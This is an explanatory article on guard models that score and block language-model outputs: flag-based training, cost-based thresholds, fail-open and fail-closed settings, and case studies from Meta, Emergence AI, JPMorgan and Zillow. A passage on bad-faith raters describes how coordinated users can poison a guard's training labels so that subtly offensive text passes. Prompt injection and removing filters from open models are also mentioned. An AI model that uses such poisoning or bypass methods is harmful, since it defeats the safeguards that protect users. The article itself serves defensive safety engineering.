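# Guard models trained on flagged answers to block high-risk language model outputs

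## How a guard model turns flags into blocked answers

A guard model is a classifier that scores the text going into or coming out of a language model and triggers an action, such as blocking, when the score is too high. Organisations often add one when they use a language model for a particular purpose, such as tutoring children or answering bank customers, because even a carefully trained model will sometimes produce answers that are wrong, unlawful or dangerous in that setting. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, and a guard that scores each answer before it reaches the user is called an output filter.

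Guard models learn from examples that someone has judged good or bad. A user flag comes from the person using the system, who marks an answer as bad by, for example, giving it a thumbs-down or rejecting a suggestion. A reviewer flag comes from a trained reviewer or domain expert, who usually follows written guidelines. User flags are easy to collect and can arrive in large numbers, but a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, rude, or just too long. Reviewer flags are harder to collect but have a more definite meaning.

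### From flags to a score

Users or reviewers flag some of the generator's answers, and the organisation converts the flags into labels, such as 1 for bad and 0 for good. It has to decide how to label unflagged answers, because most users never flag anything and the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that an answer is good. Once a guard is running, users never see the answers it blocks and so cannot flag them, a gap in the data known as selective labels. Engineers then fine-tune an existing language model on the labelled answers, which means they continue its training on the narrower task of classifying answers. The resulting guard scores each new answer and compares the score with a threshold. Answers that score above the threshold are not sent as written.

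The same flags could instead provide a reward, a number that the generator is trained to increase. However, a generator trained this way can become less accurate as it learns to give answers that raters like.

A binary classifier takes a text and returns a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is bad. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, a penalty for putting low probability on the correct label. With y as the label, the loss on one example is

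−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a bad answer, only the first term counts. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the guard gives the bad answer p = 0.9, 0.69 if it gives p = 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives p = 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. If 30 of every 100 similar answers in the training data are bad, the average loss is lowest when the guard gives all of them p = 0.3, which is why one can hope to read the score as a probability.

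Engineers get p from a language model in two main ways. They can attach a small classification head, a few extra layers that output one probability for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Or they can have the model generate its verdict as a word and use the probability it assigned to the first token (a word or word fragment). *Llama Guard*, described below, uses the second method. *TWGuard* (2026), which covers a guard for a local linguistic context, uses the same method to get a score with an adjustable threshold.

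A guard makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a good answer that it blocks, and a false negative is a bad answer that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that the guard blocks. Recall is the share of bad answers that it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked answers that are bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

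The training set can be small. Google's guidance for developers describes a hate-speech classifier that reached an F1 of 0.80 after training on 200 labelled comments and about 0.84 after 800. The classifier uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A guard can also help find examples for its own further training. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recommends using PromptGuard, a classifier for malicious prompts, to pick out suspicious inputs for people to label, and fine-tuning it on realistic inputs from a specific application when precision matters.

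### General guards and guards for one use

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the standard example of a general safety classifier. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to recognise six kinds of content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. They took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write a mix of compliant and refusing answers. Meta's red team, staff who normally attack models to find faults, then labelled both the prompts and the answers. This produced 13,997 prompts and responses, a quarter of which were kept for evaluation. The categories were unevenly covered, with 4,292 responses under criminal planning and 96 under self-harm.

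Llama Guard classifies prompts and responses as separate tasks because a user's request and a model's answer pose different risks. It also receives the written policy as part of its input. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from that policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the rules it was given. A developer can therefore switch policies without retraining the model. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), however, this adaptation remains limited outside toxicity-related domains.

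*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) says that domain-specific risks may look benign. For example, a bank may forbid its chatbot to give financial advice, so a reply that recommends a fund would break the bank's rules even though it contains nothing hateful or violent. A guard model trained for one use learns the rules for that use and can ignore most other risks.

A small guard trained for one application can outperform a larger general model. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guards for two internal applications at JPMorgan Chase, starting from a Gemma model with one billion parameters. The first guard checked queries to a search engine over financial reports for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the application's instructions. Its training data were 500 harmless queries from the logs and 500 unsafe ones written by a language model. On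 581 real queries with human labels, it scored a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 0.92, against 0.73 for GPT-5.2 working from a written prompt. The second guard, which detected off-topic questions to a cash-management chatbot, scored only 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2. Both guards read queries rather than answers, and neither learned its unsafe class from flags, so the experiment supports narrow training in general more than training on flags in particular.

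Accuracy can mislead when most test queries are safe. Before any training, the small Gemma model was 77% accurate on the off-topic test, slightly better than the trained guard's 76%. But 154 of the 200 queries were safe, so a guard that passed every query would match the untrained model's accuracy and its macro F1 of 0.44.

*ExpGuard* (2026) reports a guard that classifies both queries and answers in finance, medicine and law. It beat WildGuard, a general guard, by up to 15.3% in classifying answers on tests that included a set annotated by domain experts. General guards can also block too much. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 passed only 57% of the harmless inputs in their tests, Llama Guard 4 passed 64%, and WildGuard passed 92%. Some of those inputs contained deliberate noise such as typing errors, which makes them harder to classify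 than ordinary traffic.

### What happens when the guard fires

The simplest action is to replace the answer with a fixed apology. This takes little compute and is predictable, but a user whose answer was fine gets nothing. A milder option is to correct the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two options for developers, blocking the content or masking it, which replaces the flagged part with an identifier and keeps the rest. Masking suits a leaked account number better than a wrong diagnosis, where the error may affect the whole answer.

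Regeneration means running the generator again. In the version that *Generative AI Security* (2024) describes, the generator writes ten answers to each prompt, a second model scores how well each one follows the rules, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This works but takes roughly ten times as much computation. Huang and colleagues use the extra computation only on suspicious requests. Their guard reads the user's query, writes a short explanation of the risk, and puts it in front of the query before the generator answers again. The added delay was 2–3% when one request in a thousand was harmful and 8–10% when one in ten was.

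An organisation can also send the answer to a person, who releases, edits or rejects it. This is practical for a draft letter but much less so for a live conversation. A guard can also run without intervening. Microsoft offers an "annotate" setting for models alongside "annotate and block", and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an inspect-only mode. Before turning on blocking, a new guard's owners can run it this way for a while to count the good answers it would have blocked.

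Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the generator produces it. Microsoft's content filter for Azure OpenAI releases a streamed answer in segments until it detects a violation, so the user may already have read the beginning. Without streaming, the filter normally withholds the whole answer if it detects a violation.

A system needs a preset rule for when its guard breaks down or responds too slowly. It can fail open, which delivers the answer unchecked, or fail closed, which delivers nothing. The Azure filter fails open and includes an error note in the response that developers can check for. Google Cloud's integration also skips the check if its Model Armor guard is unreachable or returns an error, and the documentation warns that unscreened text can get through. MuleSoft's connector to Amazon's guardrails rejects the request after waiting five seconds, unless the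 developer has set it to fail open. Redpanda's gateway always rejects the request when its guard fails.

### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 looks natural, but it is right only if both kinds of error cost the same. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a good answer and C_miss the cost of delivering a bad one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the guard blocks an answer that is bad with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. If it delivers the answer, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

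p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in the form above. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, so the guard should block even an answer that is 94% likely to be fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The threshold can also vary from case to case because some mistakes are worse than others. For example, a wrong dose is worse than wrong opening hours.

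The rule also gives a rough answer to whether the system should fail open or closed. When the guard is down and there is no score, the best available estimate of p is the base rate, the share of all answers that are bad before any filtering. With a threshold of 0.05, failing open is the better choice at a base rate of 1%, but failing closed is better at 10%. Failing closed during a long outage may, however, annoy users more than the same number of scattered refusals.

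*To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that the cost-based threshold needs p to be a calibrated probability, so that about one in five answers scored 0.2 is actually bad. A score that only ranks answers from better to worse is not enough. If calibration is doubtful, engineers can try many thresholds on labelled data held back from training, add up the costs at each, and keep the threshold with the lowest total.

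Training data distorts a guard model's calibration in a predictable way, because builders tend to include a much higher share of bad examples than real traffic contains. Lakara and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of safe and unsafe queries. Elkan showed how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, and the conversion is easiest in odds. On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is bad. If only 1% of real traffic is bad, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 in 11, and the probability is about 8%. Elkan's result requires that nothing but the base rate has changed. No such formula can correct for a wider distribution shift, in which the bad answers in real traffic also look different from those in the training data.

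### A guard for schools

Emergence AI built a guard called SPADE for an educational platform serving American schools, and its published error rates show how much the base rate matters. In *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) describe assembling 23,304 queries that young pupils might put to a chatbot. The queries covered safe topics such as recycling, unsafe ones such as racist ideologies, and ones the team considered unsuitable for the age group, such as divorce. After a review of the initial labels, 9,053 queries counted as inappropriate. A large language model then annotated a quarter of the collection for training, and the team used no user flags at any stage.

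The most accurate version had a recall of 80.83% and a false positive rate of 7.56%. Niknazar and colleagues give no base rate for live traffic, but if we assume that 1% of 10,000 messages are bad, the guard blocks about 81 of the 100 bad messages and misses 19. It also blocks 7.56% of the 9,900 good ones, or about 748. Fewer than one in ten of the 829 blocked messages are therefore bad.

| Version, at an assumed 1% base rate | Bad messages caught, of 100 | Good messages blocked, of 9,900 | Precision |
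|---|---|---|---|
| Published, long prompt | 81 | 748 | 9.7% |
| Published, short prompt | 74 | 634 | 10.5% |
| Hypothetical: same recall as the long prompt, false positive rate 0.5% | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The low precision is easy to overlook because the published F1 of 0.84 implies a precision of about 88% on the test set. Roughly two in five test messages were bad, so there were far fewer good ones to block by mistake. Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

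precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

When bad answers are rare, lowering the false positive rate f improves precision much more than raising recall r does. Perfect recall would raise the school guard's precision to only about 12%, while cutting f to 0.5% would raise it to 62%.

A guard with 10% precision blocks about nine good messages for each bad one it stops, so it is better than no guard if one miss does more harm than about nine wrong blocks. A school might well accept that ratio for sexual content shown to a seven-year-old, but might not for a question about divorce. Besides withholding good answers, false positives noticeably degraded the user experience and raised maintenance costs in the field deployment behind *TWGuard*.

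The published rates are uncertain because the test set seems to have been small. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 120 bad and 172 good messages, in which the guard caught 97 of the bad ones and blocked 13 of the good ones. A guard that wrongly blocks 0.5% of good messages would block, on average, less than one of 172, so proving such a rate takes thousands of good examples. The test messages were also all queries. The platform sends generated text through the same guard, but Niknazar and colleagues do not report separate error rates for answers.

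The same arithmetic appears in citation checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models on this task and found that when 2% of entries were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct.

### Several guards, and the time they take

False positives add up when an answer has to pass several checks. If each of k guards wrongly blocks a share f of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, a good answer survives all of them with probability (1 − f)^k. The share blocked by at least one is

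1 − (1 − f)^k.

At the school guard's rate of 7.56%, two checks block 14.5% of good messages and five block 32.5%. At 0.5%, five checks block 2.5%. Real guards often wrongly block the same texts, so the actual total is smaller than the formula predicts, though it cannot fall below the rate of the worst single guard. Repeated checks by a single guard can also produce this effect. Almost every service on the Emergence platform calls the same guard, often more than once in a single interaction, because the platform checks uploaded documents and retrieved passages as well as questions and answers.

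Each check also takes time. Niknazar and colleagues set a target of one second for the median response on inputs of 500 to 1,000 tokens, at 50 queries a second, and three seconds on inputs of up to 3,000 tokens. These targets limited the size of the guard. The team compared fine-tuned models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and chose Mistral 7B, which caught 72.5% of bad messages in the first round. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 caught 67.5%, less than the 69.2% caught by Gemma 2B, the smallest candidate. Adding long passages to the training data then raised Mistral's recall to 80.83%, but it also raised the false positive rate above the earlier 5.23%.

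To make the guard faster, Niknazar and colleagues cut its instructions from 397 tokens to 100. They also shortened its output, since a model generates output one token at a time. The original output was a verdict with scores for attributes such as violence and religion, and they replaced it with a compact code that leaves out every zero. Recall fell from 80.83% to 74.17%, and the false positive rate fell to 6.4%. On the inferred test set, the faster guard caught eight fewer bad messages and blocked two fewer good ones. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear from these figures how much of the loss came from the shorter prompt. They judged the trade acceptable and used the faster guard, with its lower recall, in their later evaluations.

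## Meta's public chatbots: what a classifier learns from users' ratings

Unlike the school and JPMorgan guards, some classifiers learn from users' reactions. Meta (Facebook until 2021) has published unusually detailed results on this approach. Between 2019 and 2023, its researchers built a series of chatbots for open-ended conversation, collected ratings of their replies, and tested how much a classifier could learn from those ratings.

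### 2019: estimating whether the user is satisfied

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected its own training data. After each exchange, a classifier estimated the person's satisfaction as a score. If the score fell below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. The person's answer became a new training example for the model that generated the chatbot's replies.

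The classifier was a small neural network that read the chatbot's last reply and the person's response to it. To train it, the team paid crowdworkers to chat with the bot and rate each reply from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 counted as dissatisfied and ratings of 3 to 5 as satisfied. The team discarded replies rated 2 to separate the classes more cleanly, so the reported accuracy is probably higher than it would be on all replies.

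With 1,000 training examples, the classifier detected dissatisfaction with precision and recall of 0.84. With 40,000, precision rose to 0.96 and recall stayed the same. A hand-written list of text patterns, which matched complaints such as "what are you talking about?", had a precision of 0.91 but caught only 27% of the bad replies. Hancock and colleagues also tried using the generator's uncertainty as a warning sign. Tuned to be right at least half the time, that method caught 4% of the bad replies. Many questions have several good answers, so a generator's uncertainty can be high even when it isn't about to make a mistake.

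The classifier did well largely because its input included users' responses to the chatbot, and people who get a senseless reply tend to say so. This made it unsuitable as an output filter, since users respond only after they have seen the bad reply.

The team also tried to pick out very good replies for the generator to imitate. They retrained the classifier with replies rated 5 as one class and replies rated 1 to 3 as the other. Even with more than 34,000 examples, precision never exceeded 0.70 at a recall of at least 10%. Complaints resemble one another, since most express confusion or ask for clarification, but a very good reply just leads to more ordinary conversation. Recognising one would require judging what makes a good next line, which is the generator's own task.

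Replies that drew no complaint were also poor training material. After training on 20,000 lines of human conversation, the chatbot could pick the right next line out of 20 candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 32,000 of its own replies that the classifier had scored above 0.5 cut this to 22.7%. Adding 60,000 of users' answers when asked what it should have said raised it to 37.8%. Users' reactions were good evidence that a reply had failed but not that it had succeeded, which is a problem for anyone building a guard, because a guard must be trained on examples of both.

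### 2020: filtering the output or retraining the generator

Researchers at the same laboratory next asked whether a chatbot needs a separate safety classifier. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) combined a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot in two ways with a classifier trained on public datasets of offensive messages. They used no user flags.

In the filtered version, the classifier checked each user message and each draft reply. If it flagged either as unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. For the other version, the team used the classifier only to prepare the training data. Wherever it flagged a message or its reply in the training conversations, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then fine-tuned the generator on the altered data.

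The test used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Human judges accepted 55.0% of the replies from the unprotected chatbot, 75.6% from the one trained to respond safely, and 87.2% from the one with the filter. The filtered chatbot had 21 more accepted replies than the safety-trained one. The judges rated only safety, so they did not mark down either chatbot for changing the subject too often. In separate comparisons of ordinary conversations, though, people showed no significant preference between the unprotected chatbot and either of the safer ones.

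In those ordinary conversations, the filtered chatbot changed the subject in 2.6% of its replies, which puts an upper limit on how often the filter replaced a good reply. The team also trained a classifier on conversations between chatbots and people trying to provoke them. With this classifier as the filter, the share of acceptable replies rose to 94.4%, and the chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies in ordinary conversations. Training the guard on data from the setting where it is used thus appears to have reduced both the number of bad replies it missed and the number of good ones it replaced.

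Xu and colleagues noted that engineers can improve a separate classifier without changing the generator. However, the classifier takes extra computation, and anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove it. They hoped that generators would eventually be safe without a classifier, but their results supported keeping one.

### 2022: guessing the ratings that users did not give

Ordinary users rate very few chatbot replies, so Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, trained a classifier to fill in the missing ratings. They started with about 39,000 replies that crowdworkers had rated and hid 80% of the ratings to imitate a real deployment. They tested the 311-million-parameter classifier with and without the user's next message as an input.

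| Replies tested | Conversation and reply only | With the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' conversations | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| Public BlenderBot 3 conversations | 56.6% | 59.7% |

The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good replies and the share of bad replies that the classifier labels correctly, so random guessing scores 50%.

The next message helped so much with the crowdworkers because the researchers required anyone who disliked a reply to explain in that message what was wrong with it, which made the label nearly obvious. Members of the public using BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had recently released, did not have to explain. On 923 of BlenderBot 3's replies, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, though it had not trained on any conversations from that deployment.

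An output filter runs before the user responds, so only the first column of figures applies to it. A classifier that uses the user's next message can still label old conversations, and Shi and colleagues used such labels to improve the chatbot. They trained a second model to rewrite bad replies using the user's complaint, generated 60 candidates for each, and kept the one that the satisfaction classifier scored highest. If the classifier rejected all 60, they skipped the example. Retraining the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections raised the share of its replies that people judged good from 33.2% to 41.9%. A method called DIRECTOR, which also trains the chatbot to avoid words typical of bad replies, raised it to 45.5%.

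*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), which introduced the crowdworkers' dataset, had already compared two ways of using the same good-or-bad ratings: reranking, in which a classifier chooses among several draft replies from an unchanged generator, and DIRECTOR, which involves retraining. People judged 37.8% of DIRECTOR's replies good, one to two percentage points more than with reranking, so in this case reranking provided much of the benefit of retraining.

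Written complaints do not always make good training data. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback users give in follow-up messages. Training a model on the content of this feedback improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### 2023: what BlenderBot 3's users flagged

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and used them to build a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

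About 31% of users gave at least one rating, and 19% of conversations contained one. Users rated only about 4.5% of the chatbot's 2.76 million replies. To check the ratings, the team had three crowdworkers judge each reply in a sample and took the majority view.

| User's reaction | Share of all replies | Share that reviewers judged bad |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 2.26% | 10.3% |
| No rating | about 95.5% | 17.5% |
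| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 1.04% | 46.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 0.85% | 61.6% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 0.21% | 29.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 0.10% | 54.2% |

When each reason for a dislike is weighted by its number of flags, reviewers agreed that a reply disliked by BlenderBot 3's users was bad only about 51% of the time. As a rough estimate from the table, if the samples are representative, users gave a thumbs-down to about 6% of the replies that reviewers would have called bad. These figures are the users' precision and recall as a classifier of bad replies. Users also missed most of the inappropriate replies, which matter most to a safety filter. Reviewers found 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, about ten times the share that users flagged for that reason.

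*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports higher agreement in an earlier trial with a small advertising campaign, where crowdworkers agreed with 79% of dislikes. That trial used a smaller version of the chatbot and attracted far fewer hostile users, so the later drop may reflect the change in audience as much as the quality of the ratings.

Xu and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell good messages from bad ones and tested them on examples where all three reviewers agreed. A classifier trained on 94,428 user ratings was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on 22,928 reviewer labels was 88.8% accurate. Adding the user ratings to the reviewer labels, after removing suspicious ratings, raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The comparison favours training on reviewer labels because reviewers also labelled the test examples. Still, training on reviewer labels gave much higher accuracy with about a quarter as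 many labels.

BlenderBot 3 also had an output filter, which replaced replies it judged unsafe with a stock message. The team retrained this filter with reviewer-labelled conversations from the deployment. Its F1 for unsafe messages rose from 51.4 to 98.4 out of 100 on deployment data, but fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on one older test of deliberately difficult messages. The gain partly reflects selective labels, because the old filter had been running throughout the deployment. Every unsafe reply that reached a user was therefore one it had missed, so it was bound to score poorly on those replies.

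The researchers also used the classifier trained on ratings to improve the generator. They labelled the chatbot's past replies with it, then trained the generator to favour the good ones over the bad. Reviewers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Members of the public gave the newer model more thumbs-ups (3.47% of replies, up from 2.12%) and slightly fewer thumbs-downs (1.40%, down from 1.63%).

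Improving the chatbot's ratings did not make it safer. In experiments with a three-billion-parameter version, 59.8% of its replies in the most hostile conversations were safe after training on predicted ratings, compared with 64.2% before. The figure rose to 99.6% only after the team added examples showing when to change the subject and when not to. However, the classifier that measured safety in this test had also picked out the unsafe training examples, so the result may be too favourable. When the team deployed the retrained chatbot, they kept a filter on its output.

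### Users who rate in bad faith

Xu and colleagues called a BlenderBot 3 conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations met this definition, and reviewers judged 23% of the human messages in them inappropriate. People who were hostile towards the chatbot still mostly rated it honestly. Reviewers disagreed with their thumbs-downs about as often as with other users', but judged only 80.9% of the replies these users liked to be good, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

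To deal with the dishonest minority, the team used a method from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It splits the ratings into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses the model to predict the ratings in the remaining part. This repeats until every rating has a prediction. The method then drops all ratings from users who repeatedly disagree with the predictions, because they are probably careless or malicious, whereas a single strange rating may be an honest difference of opinion. On BlenderBot 3's ratings, this raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

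Ju and colleagues had tested such methods on conversations with simulated users, whose trolling they controlled. Each user labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. When every user was honest, a classifier trained on the labels had an error rate of 4%. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing individual labels that disagreed with the model's prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing the worst users and then the remaining suspicious labels reduced it to 12%, fairly close to the 8% they reached by removing all the trolls' data.

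They also tried a softer version that gives each label a trust score. Let y be the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p the model's estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. The trust in that label alone is

yp + (1 − y)(1 − p).

If a user marks a message as unsafe and the model assigns a probability of 0.1 that it is unsafe, the trust in that label is 0.1. The method then takes a weighted average of this number and the average trust in the same user's other labels, and discards labels that score too low. The resulting error rate was 15%.

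All three user-based methods failed against people who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked every one as safe. The error rate was 21% without cleaning and rose to between 28% and 38% with it. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model could not detect that the labels were wrong. A group of users could use the same tactic to train a guard model to let a particular kind of text through.

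### Turning a thumbs-down into a label

A thumbs-down can thus reflect mischief as well as displeasure or a real error, and newer systems have the same problem. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from a large Chinese AI assistant and found that excessive length was the most common fault in its collection of badly received answers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that comments on research papers. Its users voted down 1.0% of the comments, and 71% of those were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail, of which only the false alarms were strictly errors.

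Explicit ratings are also rare. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 sessions. In Cider Chat, a coding assistant studied in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers rated about 0.6% of exchanges, though programming tools can also learn from whether people accept or reject suggested code. In October 2024, 75.7% of the ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude were thumbs-up, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that raters are self-selected and that their interactions may differ from ordinary use. An organisation setting a guard's threshold therefore cannot treat the share of thumbs-downs among its ratings as the base rate of bad answers.

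Hong and colleagues also measured how well a model can predict users' reactions from the conversation and the answer alone, which is all an output filter has. Their best model, trained for the task, correctly identified 72.4% of the badly received answers and 82.1% of the well-received ones. If 1% of answers were bad, a filter with those error rates would block about 18% of the good answers, and only about 4% of the answers it blocked would be bad. The model is far too inaccurate for blocking, though its scores may be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot.

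Reviewers are more consistent than users, though they may measure something different. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied an Alexa assistant that guides people through recipes and household repairs. More than 5,000 users rated their conversations from 1 to 5, mostly choosing 1 or 5. Three annotators then read 100 of these conversations and tried to rate them from the user's point of view. When the ratings were reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 among the annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users. The annotators were stricter, averaging 2.7 against the users' 3.4. Users also knew things a transcript may not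 convey, such as whether they got what they wanted. Those who finished their task gave an average rating of 4.17, and those who never started one gave 3.05.

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the guard's purpose. The user's rating is the right label for a guard meant to predict displeasure, even if the rating looks erratic to an outsider. If the guard is meant to enforce a rule, reviewers can instead label each disliked answer by whether it broke that rule. For the bank chatbot that must not give financial advice, an answer that the user disliked only for its length would then count as good.

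Flags still help decide what reviewers should read first. In the BlenderBot 3 data, about half of the disliked replies were bad, compared with 17.5% of the unrated ones, so reviewers who start with the dislikes find bad replies about three times as fast. They also need a random sample of unrated replies, because roughly 93% of all the bad replies were unrated. Without that sample, a guard would learn mainly about faults that annoy users enough to press a button, which may not include false answers that sound right.

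## Zillow's fair housing classifier: teaching a guard a legal rule

The American property website Zillow used written guidelines to label training data for a guard that enforces housing law. Such guidelines can give labels a more definite meaning than a thumbs-down has. The federal Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, disability or familial status, which mainly concerns households with children. Other federal, state and local laws add characteristics such as age, marital status and income from public assistance. These laws forbid steering, in which an agent guides buyers towards or away from a neighbourhood because of the protected characteristics of the buyers or the people who live there.

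Anyone can lawfully ask a friend which parts of Seattle are good for Latino families, but an estate agent should decline to answer the same question from a client. Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) suggests judging a chatbot's answer by whether it would be illegal coming from an agent or loan officer.

Steering can look like helpful advice. *FairHome* (Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) includes examples in which a language model was asked which Seattle areas black, white and Asian families prefer. The model named a different pair of neighbourhoods for each group and praised their schools, parks and restaurants. These answers, like the bank chatbot's financial advice, contain little that a guard trained on hate speech would detect.

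Looking for mentions of protected groups is also not enough. Bagalkotkar and colleagues treat "homes in vibrant Christian communities" as a violation because it selects neighbours by religion, but they allow "buddhist style architecture homes", which describes a building. A wheelchair user may ask for a ground-floor bedroom, but asking for a home far from people with mental illness is a violation. So is searching for neighbourhoods for young professionals, although searching for a community restricted to people over 55 is allowed.

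### Turning the law into labels

No labelled dataset for this rule existed, so Bagalkotkar and colleagues at Zillow built one. They began with property-related search queries and questions that customers had typed into Zillow's plugin for ChatGPT. Most of these were lawful, so to get violations they turned to legal experts, one of whom had spent more than a decade implementing fair housing law at a federal agency. The experts wrote some violations by hand and compiled a list of discriminatory phrases and protected characteristics, which a language model then worked into lawful queries.

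Adding a phrase did not always make a query unlawful, so the altered queries still needed labels. In the team's example, the model combined "housing vouchers" with a question about renting in Austin and produced a request for areas that accept vouchers, which is allowed.

The guard also had to check answers, so the team gave a sample of the queries to a language model and told it to respond as a property company's chatbot. For answers to unlawful queries, people labelled each sentence. Several long answers contained only one unlawful sentence, and with a single label for the whole answer, the classifier might not have learned which sentence was unlawful. For answers to lawful queries, a language model that had seen a few labelled examples proposed the labels and a human expert checked them.

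Zillow reports that adding the labelled sentences to the training data improved precision at the same recall, with the largest gain at a recall of about 0.6. If a deployed guard also checks answers sentence by sentence, a false positive rate of 0.5% per sentence means it will wrongly flag about 5% of compliant ten-sentence answers, assuming independent errors.

The experts' guidelines differ by characteristic. Any preference based on race is a violation. For religion, a buyer may ask to live near a place of worship but not among its members. Content that meets a disabled person's or veteran's needs is allowed. For marital status, almost any distinction is a violation. Under the guidelines, it is therefore correct to block a reply that lists rentals for a single mother as unlawful, even if she was only describing her household and might well consider the block a mistake.

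Three annotators labelled the first 100 examples together and refined the guidelines wherever they disagreed. They then divided up the remaining examples, which did not get the same joint review. Bagalkotkar and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous even to experts and that the annotators' own biases probably influenced the labels.

User flags would have been a poor substitute. Someone who asks for Christian neighbourhoods and gets a list will probably be satisfied, so a violation could get a thumbs-up and be labelled as a good answer.

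To enlarge the dataset, the team translated examples into another language and back, paraphrased them, replaced words with similar ones, and swapped neighbouring characters. The finished dataset, FairHome, has about 75,000 examples, 22% of which mention a protected characteristic. The team used it to fine-tune BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth as many as the first Llama Guard. Training took two passes through the data on one graphics processor.

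### A test on 100 queries

Bagalkotkar and colleagues compared the classifier with a block list and four general language models on 100 queries. The counts in the last two columns assume 50 violations and 50 lawful queries, a split that fits all the published recall figures.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Violations caught, of 50 | Lawful queries flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairHome classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 | 42 | 0 |
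| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 | 39 | 4 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 | 30 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.60 | 0.66 | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B, with examples | 0.52 | 0.64 | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 1.00 | 0.38 | 19 | 0 |
| Block list | 1.00 | 0.30 | 15 | 0 |

The classifier caught only three more violations than Mistral Large, too few to show a reliable difference in recall. The general models date from 2024 or earlier, and their prompt left out the experts' guidelines, which the annotators had. The prompt contained a question about whether a text followed fair housing and lending laws and, in the better-performing version, 11 labelled examples. The test therefore doesn't show how well a current model would do if given the guidelines.

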